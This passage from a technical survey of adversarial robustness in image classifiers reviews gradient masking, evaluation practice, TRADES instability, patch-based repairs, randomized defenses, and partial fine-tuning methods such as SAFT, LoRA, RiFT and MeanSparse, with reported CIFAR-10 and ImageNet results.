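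In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) turned this idea into a general attack. The attack runs the defended network forward unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation. They also describe two other causes of useless gradients. Random choices inside the network make each gradient a poor estimate of the average gradient, and very long chains of computation can make gradients shrink to almost nothing or explode.

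Athalye and colleagues examined nine methods from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose designers had argued that they resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, and six of the seven had an accuracy of 9% or less under the new attacks. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two methods that did not rely on such gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

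### Warning signs and the order of tests

An evaluation should start by stating what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defense, but can't predict random choices made while the network runs. The following tests go from routine to specialized, and most of them can reveal gradient masking:

1. **AutoAttack.** Run it on the repaired network at the radius the repair is meant to cover. Adversarial examples saved from the original network are not a substitute.
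2. **More steps and restarts.** Increase both for PGD until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. If single-step FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, PGD is probably getting stuck.
3. **A gradient-free attack.** Run Square separately with a large number of queries. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that a query-only attacker can, so PGD should do at least as well. It is also a bad sign if 100,000 random points in a ball include an adversarial example that PGD missed.
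4. **Larger radii.** Increase the radius until accuracy reaches zero. At a radius of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture into any other, so a network that still seems accurate has defeated the attack without being robust. With ten classes, a curve that levels off near 10% may mean that the network gives every picture the same label.
5. **An adaptive attack.** Work out which part of the repair could have blocked or misled the earlier attacks, and design an attack that avoids the problem.

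DeepProv's results give a reason to run the third test. A ResNet-18 repaired against PGD kept 63.3% accuracy under that attack, while one repaired against Square kept only 37.6% under Square. Because these are separate repairs, someone would need to run both attacks on the same repaired network to confirm the problem.

A network can pass the first four tests and still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues said their warning signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that gradients are not masked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample among defenses that inject random noise. The adaptive attack is therefore necessary even when the earlier results look normal. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, 2020) says an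 evaluation should also include the budget an attacker needs to break a defense they know about.

### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Gradient masking can also occur in networks retrained with TRADES. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. These two networks had the same settings and differed only in their random seed:

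| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

An operator who compared them by clean accuracy and PGD would choose the unstable network, which is only half as robust under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues classified a training run as unstable if accuracy under 10-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. This table shows how many of ten runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable for each combination of settings:

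| Weight β | Batch 128, learning rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A low β was the greatest risk factor for instability, and small batches and large weight updates made it worse. Instability was rare on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1 and all three at β = 3, but none at β = 6. Reducing the learning rate during training did not prevent instability at β = 1. All three such runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

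This is a good reason to prefer β = 6 for tasks with many classes. It also weakens comparisons of β that rely on 10-step PGD, including those of Yang and colleagues, because such comparisons may overestimate the robustness of networks trained with a low β.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to how TRADES generates its training attacks. The attack searches for a picture whose prediction differs from the clean one, and training then reduces that difference. Training can do this by making the prediction stable, or by making the loss so uneven that the attack can no longer find such a picture. In one unstable run, accuracy was temporarily higher on the attacked training pictures than on the clean ones. Sudden jumps in the weight updates came from the divergence penalty, while the cross-entropy term stayed steady. When Li and colleagues generated the training attacks with ordinary PGD against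 the correct label, the instability almost disappeared, but clean accuracy was 3.2 points lower than in regular TRADES runs.

To catch the problem during training, they use a measure called FOSC, the *first-order stationary condition*. If an attack on $x$ ends at $x^k$, and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss there, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x^k)\|_1 - \langle x^k - x,\; \nabla\ell(x^k)\rangle.$$

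The first term is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, multiplied by the radius. The second is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the ball if the gradient stayed the same.

Suppose a picture has two pixels with gradients 2 and −1, and the radius is 0.03. The best attack raises the first pixel by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.03. If PGD ends there, FOSC is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. If PGD raises both pixels by 0.03, FOSC is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, so PGD did not find the best attack. A sudden rise in FOSC across many pictures suggests that the attack has stopped working properly.

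Some unstable runs recovered on their own after a seemingly difficult batch caused a large weight update, and this suggested the remedy. Li and colleagues calculate FOSC after every epoch. If it exceeds a threshold, they don't keep that version of the network as the best one, and they add random noise to the pictures in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise causes large errors and therefore large updates. With the random seeds that had produced unstable networks, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5, about the same as in regular runs.

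Adversarial weight perturbation did not help. All ten runs with it at β = 1 and all ten at β = 3 were unstable. Its earlier gain for TRADES on CIFAR-10 still stands, because that gain was measured with AutoAttack.

### Patches inside a repaired ball

PatchPro's indicator compares each incoming picture with the stored originals. Suppose PatchPro has repaired the ball of radius 0.1 around a stored picture of a 3. Any altered copy within that radius switches on the right patch, whatever label the original network gives it, so an attacker can't avoid the patch without leaving the ball. The proof of the repair therefore holds in use, even against someone who has the weights, the patches and the stored pictures, provided that it covers all 784 pixels and no other ball overlaps this one.

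A tester should still test inputs just outside the ball. If one pixel differs from the stored 3 by 0.101, the system treats the picture as new and chooses patches by its general allocation rule. Robustness may therefore drop sharply just beyond the repaired radius, and a test at exactly that radius would miss the drop.

The repairs for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet need a further test because their proofs cover only a box of sampled features, not the whole ball of pictures. AutoAttack found no adversarial example in any of these balls when Chi and colleagues used their standard small patches. A more specific attack would search each ball for pictures whose features lie as far outside the box as possible, where the proof does not apply.

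### A 3 altered to look like an 8

For inputs outside the repaired balls, PatchPro chooses patches using the label that the original network gives the unaltered picture. A deployed system under attack usually doesn't have the unaltered picture.

Suppose the original network correctly labels an unaltered 3, with scores of 6 for "3" and 4 for "8". An attacker changes the picture so that the scores become 4.5 and 5. The patches for repaired 3s add 10 to the score for "3", and those for repaired 8s add 10 to the score for "8":

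| Situation | Picture used to choose patches | Score for "3" | Score for "8" | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | unaltered, labeled "3" | 14.5 | 5 | "3" |
| Deployed system | altered, labeled "8" | 4.5 | 15 | "8" |

In the deployed system, an attacker can switch on the wrong patches just by fooling the original network, without knowing that the patches exist. Those patches then reinforce the attacker's label.

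This explains why PatchPro's test-set accuracy under attack exactly equals clean accuracy. If the patches chosen for the unaltered picture are strong enough to determine the final label, every attacked copy gets the label the original network gave the unaltered picture, so the answer is correct exactly when the original network was correct without an attack.

The results fit this explanation closely. The VGG19 matched its clean accuracy of 93.4%, and the ResNet-18 matched its clean accuracy of 88.3%, at both 4/255 and 8/255 and for every repair set from 50 to 1,000 failures. A real gain in robustness should depend at least somewhat on the radius. The VGG19's score at 8/255 is also above the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for any network.

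Chi and colleagues also tested larger patches, with three hidden layers of 200 units. On the ResNet-18 at 4/255, these scored between 60.0% and 87.2%. The larger patches apparently did not always determine the label, but they never scored above the clean accuracy of 88.3%. On MNIST, too, each of the three networks had a highest score equal to its clean accuracy.

A program could get the same scores without any patches by storing the original network's label for each unaltered test picture and returning it for every altered copy. The published scores are therefore almost no evidence of how robust a system is when it has never seen the unaltered picture.

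A fair test would choose the patches again for every picture used in the attack. The simplest version attacks the original network alone, then runs the patched network on the resulting pictures. If the patches reinforce whatever label the original network gives, accuracy under attack should be about the same as before the repair. On CIFAR-10, accuracy would probably be close to zero, as it was for the networks that CARE left almost unchanged. This is a prediction, because Chi and colleagues report only scores with fixed patches.

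### Detecting the attack first

Chi and colleagues address this problem by first running a detector, then recovering the attacked picture's correct label. They cite model mutation testing, which makes many slightly changed copies of a network and checks how often the copies disagree about a picture. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to a decision boundary, where small changes to the network can easily flip the label.

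However, if a detector can reliably recover the correct label, the system could return that label, and the patches would add little outside the repaired balls. The whole system's robustness would then depend on the detector, which an attacker could also target. The obvious adaptive attack on mutation testing would keep altering the picture after its label changes, until most of the mutated copies yield the same wrong label.

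One of the seven methods that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 was proposed for detecting adversarial examples. Their attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% at radius 0.031. This doesn't prove that other detectors will fail, but it shows why a detection rate measured on ordinary attacks, such as the 90.5% that Ben Hmida and Khan report for NeuroTrace, is not enough. A proper test would count an attack as successful if a picture both gets past the detector and receives the wrong label.

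### Averaging over a random repair

DefEnSyn's random choice among 30 repair programs hinders the Square attack, but an attacker can send each picture several times and average the scores.

In the earlier example, a useful change lowers the correct label's lead by 0.1, while the choice of program shifts it by about 0.5 in either direction. If these shifts are roughly normally distributed, comparing one query before the change with one after it gives the right answer only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 queries before and 100 after cuts the random error to a tenth and makes the comparison right about 92% of the time, but the attack then needs 100 times as many queries for each change it tests.

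Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of averaging on a similar defense. They added random noise to the internal features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of about 95%. The table gives its accuracy under three query attacks:

| Attack | No averaging, 1,000 queries | Average of 10, 1,000 queries | Average of 10, 10,000 queries |
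|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 54.5% | 37.3% | 21.1% |
| SignHunt | 35.1% | 21.5% | 11.3% |
| NES | 91.8% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

Averaging helped Square and SignHunt even with the same total number of queries, although the attacker could then test only a tenth as many changes. The larger budget alone does not explain the final result for Square, because a similarly defended ResNet-50 still had 52.8% accuracy in a separate test with 10,000 queries and no averaging. Averaging did not help NES, which estimates a gradient from many random changes and so already averages out some of the noise.

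Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen ran their attacks on DefEnSyn with default settings and report no test in which the attacker averages over its 30 programs. Their results suggest that averaging would matter, since a single fixed program did not improve accuracy under Square, and averaging over all 30 also gives the attacker a fixed target. It is unknown how much of DefEnSyn's advantage would remain, because averaging 30 different programs might itself make the network somewhat more robust.

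An attacker with the weights and programs would not need repeated queries. All 30 programs act just before the last layer, so the attacker can compute a picture's features once, run every program on them, and calculate the exact average and its gradient. This takes little more computation than an ordinary PGD step. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) studies a closely related design that chooses at random among several whole networks. It finds that standard PGD attacks overestimate the robustness of such systems, and it introduces an attack better suited to them.

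The best adaptive attack depends on the defense. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, tested two adaptive versions of Square, averaging and Pendulum, on an ImageNet transformer. Against a defense that multiplies the network's scores by a random factor, averaging succeeded on 36.2% of pictures and Pendulum on 23.6%. AAA changes the scores by a fixed rule, so a repeated query returns the same answer and averaging gains nothing from the extra queries. Against AAA, averaging succeeded on only 21.9% of pictures and Pendulum on 40.5%.

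Testers of a randomized repair also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues count an altered picture as adversarial only if the network's average output gives the wrong label. Suppose a picture fools 6 of DefEnSyn's 30 programs, but the average output is still correct. The attack has failed by this definition, but each submission has a 20% chance of getting a wrong answer, and an attacker who submits the picture ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one. If one wrong answer can cause harm, testers should count every picture that fools any program.

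## Retraining only part of the network

Adversarial training normally changes every weight, while many patching methods change only a few. Some intermediate methods adversarially train a small share of the weights. Others start from an adversarially trained network and then change one layer or the way the network computes its features.

### Sparse adversarial fine-tuning

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, introduced SAFT, which starts from an ordinary trained network. It runs one epoch of adversarial training and scores each weight by the average size of its gradient on attacked pictures $x'$:

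$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L(\theta, x', y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

SAFT scores each weight using its gradients on different pictures. For example, a weight with a gradient of 0.3 on one picture and −0.5 on another gets a score of 0.4. SAFT then selects the 5% of weights with the highest scores and runs 40 epochs of PGD training at 8/255 in which only those weights can change. Fault localization also ranks weights before changing a few, but SAFT trains the selected weights on the full training set.

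The gradients were concentrated in a small fraction of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total in ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, and 43% in a ResNet-50. Setting the top 5% to zero in an adversarially trained ViT-B reduced its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while setting a random 5% to zero reduced it to 39.5%. Zeroing the top 5% also reduced clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these weights matter for ordinary classification too.

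The choice of weights made a large difference to training. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B four times, each time with a different 5% of the weights:

| Weights chosen by | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 52.3% | 11.9% |
| Size of the weight | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Gradient on clean pictures | 54.3% | 25.4% |
| Gradient on attacked pictures (SAFT) | 82.6% | 44.4% |

The selection hardly depends on the attack. Sets chosen with PGD, AutoAttack and another gradient attack, CW, shared 83% to 92% of their weights.

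The next table compares SAFT with full adversarial training and with LoRA, which trains small added modules. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Swin-B is a transformer about as large as ViT-B, and ViT-S is a quarter of that size.

| Network and data | Full training | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% / 41.2% | 79.5% / 38.6% | 82.6% / 41.6% |
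| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.1% / 40.5% | 75.6% / 35.0% | 78.1% / 38.5% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.0% / 35.9% | 67.3% / 29.9% | 67.4% / 33.2% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.1% / 22.6% | 60.8% / 19.8% | 62.6% / 21.8% |
| ViT-B, Tiny ImageNet | 58.8% / 14.9% | 55.5% / 4.9% | 54.4% / 14.3% |

SAFT was about as robust as full training on ViT-B and 2 to 3 points less robust on the other two networks. Its clean accuracy was always 1.5 to 5 points lower than full training's. The full-training baseline was itself well below the original TRADES network's 53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so SAFT has matched full training only at a level of robustness far below that of the best retrained networks.

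SAFT also works with other training losses. With the TRADES loss on ViT-B, it reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 41.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 86.2% and 41.4% for full training. With MART, however, it trailed full training by 5.2 points on clean images and 4.2 points under attack.

SAFT uses less memory than full training but is no faster. On ViT-B, its memory use peaked at 5.6 GiB instead of 6.6 GiB, because the optimizer stores running averages only for the selected weights. Both methods took about 4.8 hours for 40 epochs, since SAFT still computes every gradient. Choosing the weights takes SAFT one more epoch, or about seven minutes.

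Even 5% may be more than SAFT needs. When SAFT retrained only 1% of the weights, ViT-B kept 81.5% clean accuracy and 40.8% under AutoAttack. The reported counts are also lower than the 5% setting implies. The matrices that SAFT searches contain nearly all of ViT-B's weights, so 5% of them would be about 4.2 million, but Wang and colleagues report 3.1 million, or 3.6% of the network. For the other transformers, the shares were 3.7% and 4.8%. How SAFT counts the weights is worth checking before reimplementing it.

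### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ is 768 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 768, so together they have 49,152 weights. LoRA can change every entry of $W$, but its update can use only 32 linear combinations of $W$'s inputs, while SAFT can independently change each selected entry.

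Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, argue that plain LoRA is poorly suited to adversarial training. They compared an ordinary ViT-B with an adversarially trained one and found the largest differences in layer normalization, which LoRA doesn't change. Their adapter, LNLoRA, therefore has its own trainable normalization step:

$$h = Wx + BA\,\mathrm{LN}(x).$$

They add these adapters to the first layer and the final classifier as well as to the attention and feed-forward layers. After training, an operator can merge a plain LoRA adapter into $W$, but an LNLoRA adapter must stay separate because normalization is not a weighted sum.

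Yuan and colleagues report that their method trains about 5% as many weights as full adversarial training and loses only 1 to 2 points of accuracy under various attacks on CIFAR-10. In the SAFT experiments, LNLoRA on ViT-B was 2.1 points behind full training under AutoAttack and 5.5 points behind on clean images. It was barely better than plain LoRA there, and on Tiny ImageNet its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 5.7%.

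DoRA, which trains the length and direction of the weights separately, came closer to SAFT, with 80.2% clean accuracy and 40.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues conclude that the low-rank restriction itself limits robustness. But they describe a single learning rate for all the methods, and adapters may need a different one, which could explain part of the gap. LoRA also took longer than full training, at 7.1 hours for 40 epochs.

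### Recovering clean accuracy with RiFT

RiFT starts after adversarial training and tries to recover some of the lost clean accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, reasoned that if robustness hardly depends on one layer, that layer can be retrained on clean pictures without much harm. The method has three steps:

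1. Attack the training pictures with PGD and store the results. For each layer in turn, change its weights to increase the loss on these pictures as much as possible, with the size of the change limited to 10% of the size of the layer's weights. The increase in loss measures how critical the layer is.
2. Retrain the least critical layer for ten epochs on the unaltered training pictures, leaving all the other layers unchanged.
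3. Mix the old and new weights, $\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$, and choose the $\alpha$ with the highest clean accuracy that costs at most 0.1 points of robust accuracy. The best value was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Layers differed widely in how much changing them could lower robust accuracy. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the worst change to one convolution in the second stage lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points, while the worst change to a convolution in the last stage lowered it by 53 points, to almost zero.

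Zhu and colleagues tested three networks on each of three data sets. Clean accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points, and accuracy under 10-step PGD changed by at most 0.1. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.3 points. They also retrained different parts of the standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Part retrained on clean pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
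| None | 81.5% | 53.6% |
| Least critical layer | 83.4% | 53.7% |
| Most critical layer | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| Last layer | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| All layers | 83.6% | 52.7% |

The choice of layer did not affect clean accuracy and changed robustness by about one point. Even that difference is uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues probably chose $\alpha$ differently for the last three rows, which show a larger loss of robustness than step 3 allows.

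They also prove that the criticality score limits how much the robust loss can rise, assuming the weights stay within the 10% limit and the attacks adapt to the new weights. The guarantee does not cover the retrained network, because step 1 uses stored attacks and step 2 does not limit the weights.

The gains may also be slightly overstated, because Zhu and colleagues used test accuracy to choose between versions of the network. They did not run AutoAttack, so an operator should run that attack before and after applying RiFT.

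### Adding trainable weights during training

SAFT chooses its weights once, but the most important weights change as training proceeds. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores at epoch 10, only 56% of the top weights were in the original selection.

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes the set of trainable weights during training. It starts with a ResNet-18 whose eight blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width, then widens one block by about 15% at regular intervals. The new channels' output weights start at zero, so widening a block does not change the network's predictions until training adjusts those weights.

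GRAPE decides which block to widen by measuring how many independent directions each block's outputs use on attacked images, then dividing that number by the block's internal width. If two blocks each use 40 directions, but one has 80 channels and the other has 160, their scores are 0.5 and 0.25, and GRAPE widens the first.

The full method also includes a stabilizing penalty based partly on adversarial weight perturbation. Ye and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

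| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Growth only | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Stabilizing penalty only | 81.7% | 56.1% |
| Penalty, growth in a fixed order | 82.5% | 56.5% |
| Penalty, growth guided by the score (GRAPE) | 82.4% | 56.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty. With the penalty in place, guided growth added only 0.9 points, although the resulting network had 21% fewer weights and needed about the same computation to classify a picture. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test GRAPE with AutoAttack. GRAPE also trains a new network from scratch, so it can replace a faulty network but not repair one.

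### MeanSparse

MeanSparse keeps every weight of an adversarially trained network and changes the values that enter its activation functions. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, run the training set through the network once and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel. From then on, the network replaces any value $a$ close to the mean with the mean itself:

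$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.5 and a value of 0.8 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information the network can use about a clean picture, but an attacker can still manipulate them.

MeanSparse raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, the highest figure in Bunzel's survey. Clean accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points. On ImageNet, MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of a Swin-L from 59.56% to 62.12%. The pass through the training set took less than two minutes for two other CIFAR-10 networks.

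These gains need a closer look because the gradient is zero inside the flat range. As *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) points out, gradient masking is one of the most common reasons a defense looks effective and later fails. Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and ran two more tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with $\alpha = 0.2$. In the first, MeanSparse raised accuracy under the gradient-free Square attack from 57.4% to 60.3%. For the second, they designed an adaptive version of PGD that avoids changing features in the flat range, where MeanSparse would erase the change. This attack reduced the gain only from 2.3 points to 2.0.

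This is good evidence that most of the gain is real, but the adaptive attack leaves the blocked gradients in place. A stronger test would ignore the flat range in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues' attack does, so that PGD could push features out of that range.

MeanSparse does almost nothing for an ordinary network. It left an ordinary ResNet-18 with at most 0.03% accuracy under attack at 4/255. This adds to the doubts about the large gains reported for DeepProv's similar correction on an ordinary ResNet-18.

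Other changes to the computation have had mixed results. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports gains that held under AutoAttack with more steps and restarts. For two competing methods, CAAA and SODEF, gradient-free attacks succeeded more often than AutoAttack, which is a sign of gradient masking.

### Robustness reprogramming

Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, replace the weighted sum that each unit computes. A sum of $D$ products equals $D$ times their average, and one extreme value can shift an average a long way. Their version moves toward the median by giving less weight to products far from the current estimate $z$:

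$$z_{\text{new}} = D\,\frac{\sum_d w_d\, a_d x_d}{\sum_d w_d}, \qquad w_d = \frac{1}{|a_d x_d - z/D|}.$$

Suppose the four products are normally 1, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, which add up to 4.2. If an attack changes the last one to 4.9, the ordinary sum rises to 8, and one round of reweighting reduces it to about 5.7. The method helps less if the attack shifts all the products a little, because the median then shifts too. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found larger gains against attacks that concentrate on fewer pixels than against attacks limited only by a radius.

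Each layer mixes the two results, with a share $\lambda$ for the ordinary sum. An operator can set $\lambda$ by hand, train only the values of $\lambda$, or train all the weights as well. Hou and colleagues compared these options on a narrow ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 67.9% | 41.5% | 3.2% |
| λ = 0.9, no training | 59.2% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
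| λ = 0.8, no training | 40.8% | 28.3% | 13.7% |
| Only λ trained | 69.1% | 44.1% | 12.6% |
| Everything trained | 71.8% | 50.9% | 30.0% |

Without training, the new computation reduced both clean accuracy and robustness at 8/255. Training only the values of $\lambda$ raised accuracy under attack by 2.6 points, but the large gains required training all the weights.

On a full-width ResNet-18, the version with all weights trained reached 52.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.9% for adversarial weight perturbation, the best of the other methods tested. The gain thus holds under a strong standard attack. However, Hou and colleagues report no adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the new computation, and 30% accuracy at 32/255 is surprisingly high for a narrow network. The ResNet-18 that Amini and colleagues trained had only 12% accuracy at 16/255. The figures need to be tested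 with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on them.

### Data requirements and small repair sets

None of these studies tried a repair set of 50 to 1,000 failures. They all used ordinary training sets, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 pictures:

| Method | Starting network | Use of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| SAFT | ordinary | 1 epoch to choose weights, 40 to train |
| LoRA and LNLoRA (in the SAFT tests) | ordinary | 40 epochs |
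| RiFT | adversarially trained | attacks to rank layers, then 10 epochs on clean pictures |
| GRAPE | none | full adversarial training |
| MeanSparse | adversarially trained | one pass to record means and deviations |
| Robustness reprogramming | ordinary or adversarially trained | none to 5 epochs, depending on the version |

MeanSparse could probably work with much less data. A thousand independent values would estimate a channel's mean to within about 3% of its standard deviation, well below the flat range of 20%. Recording the means requires no labels, although choosing $\alpha$ does. But it uses ordinary pictures and doesn't use a list of failures.

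SAFT would be the natural method to try on a repair set. Keeping 95% of the weights fixed might limit the loss of clean accuracy that Chi and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned with TRADES on a few hundred failures. But in the SAFT experiments, adversarially training a random 5% of ViT-B's weights cut its clean accuracy from 96% to 52%, even with all 50,000 pictures. SAFT also leaves 3.1 million weights free to change, so the network could easily memorize a thousand failures.
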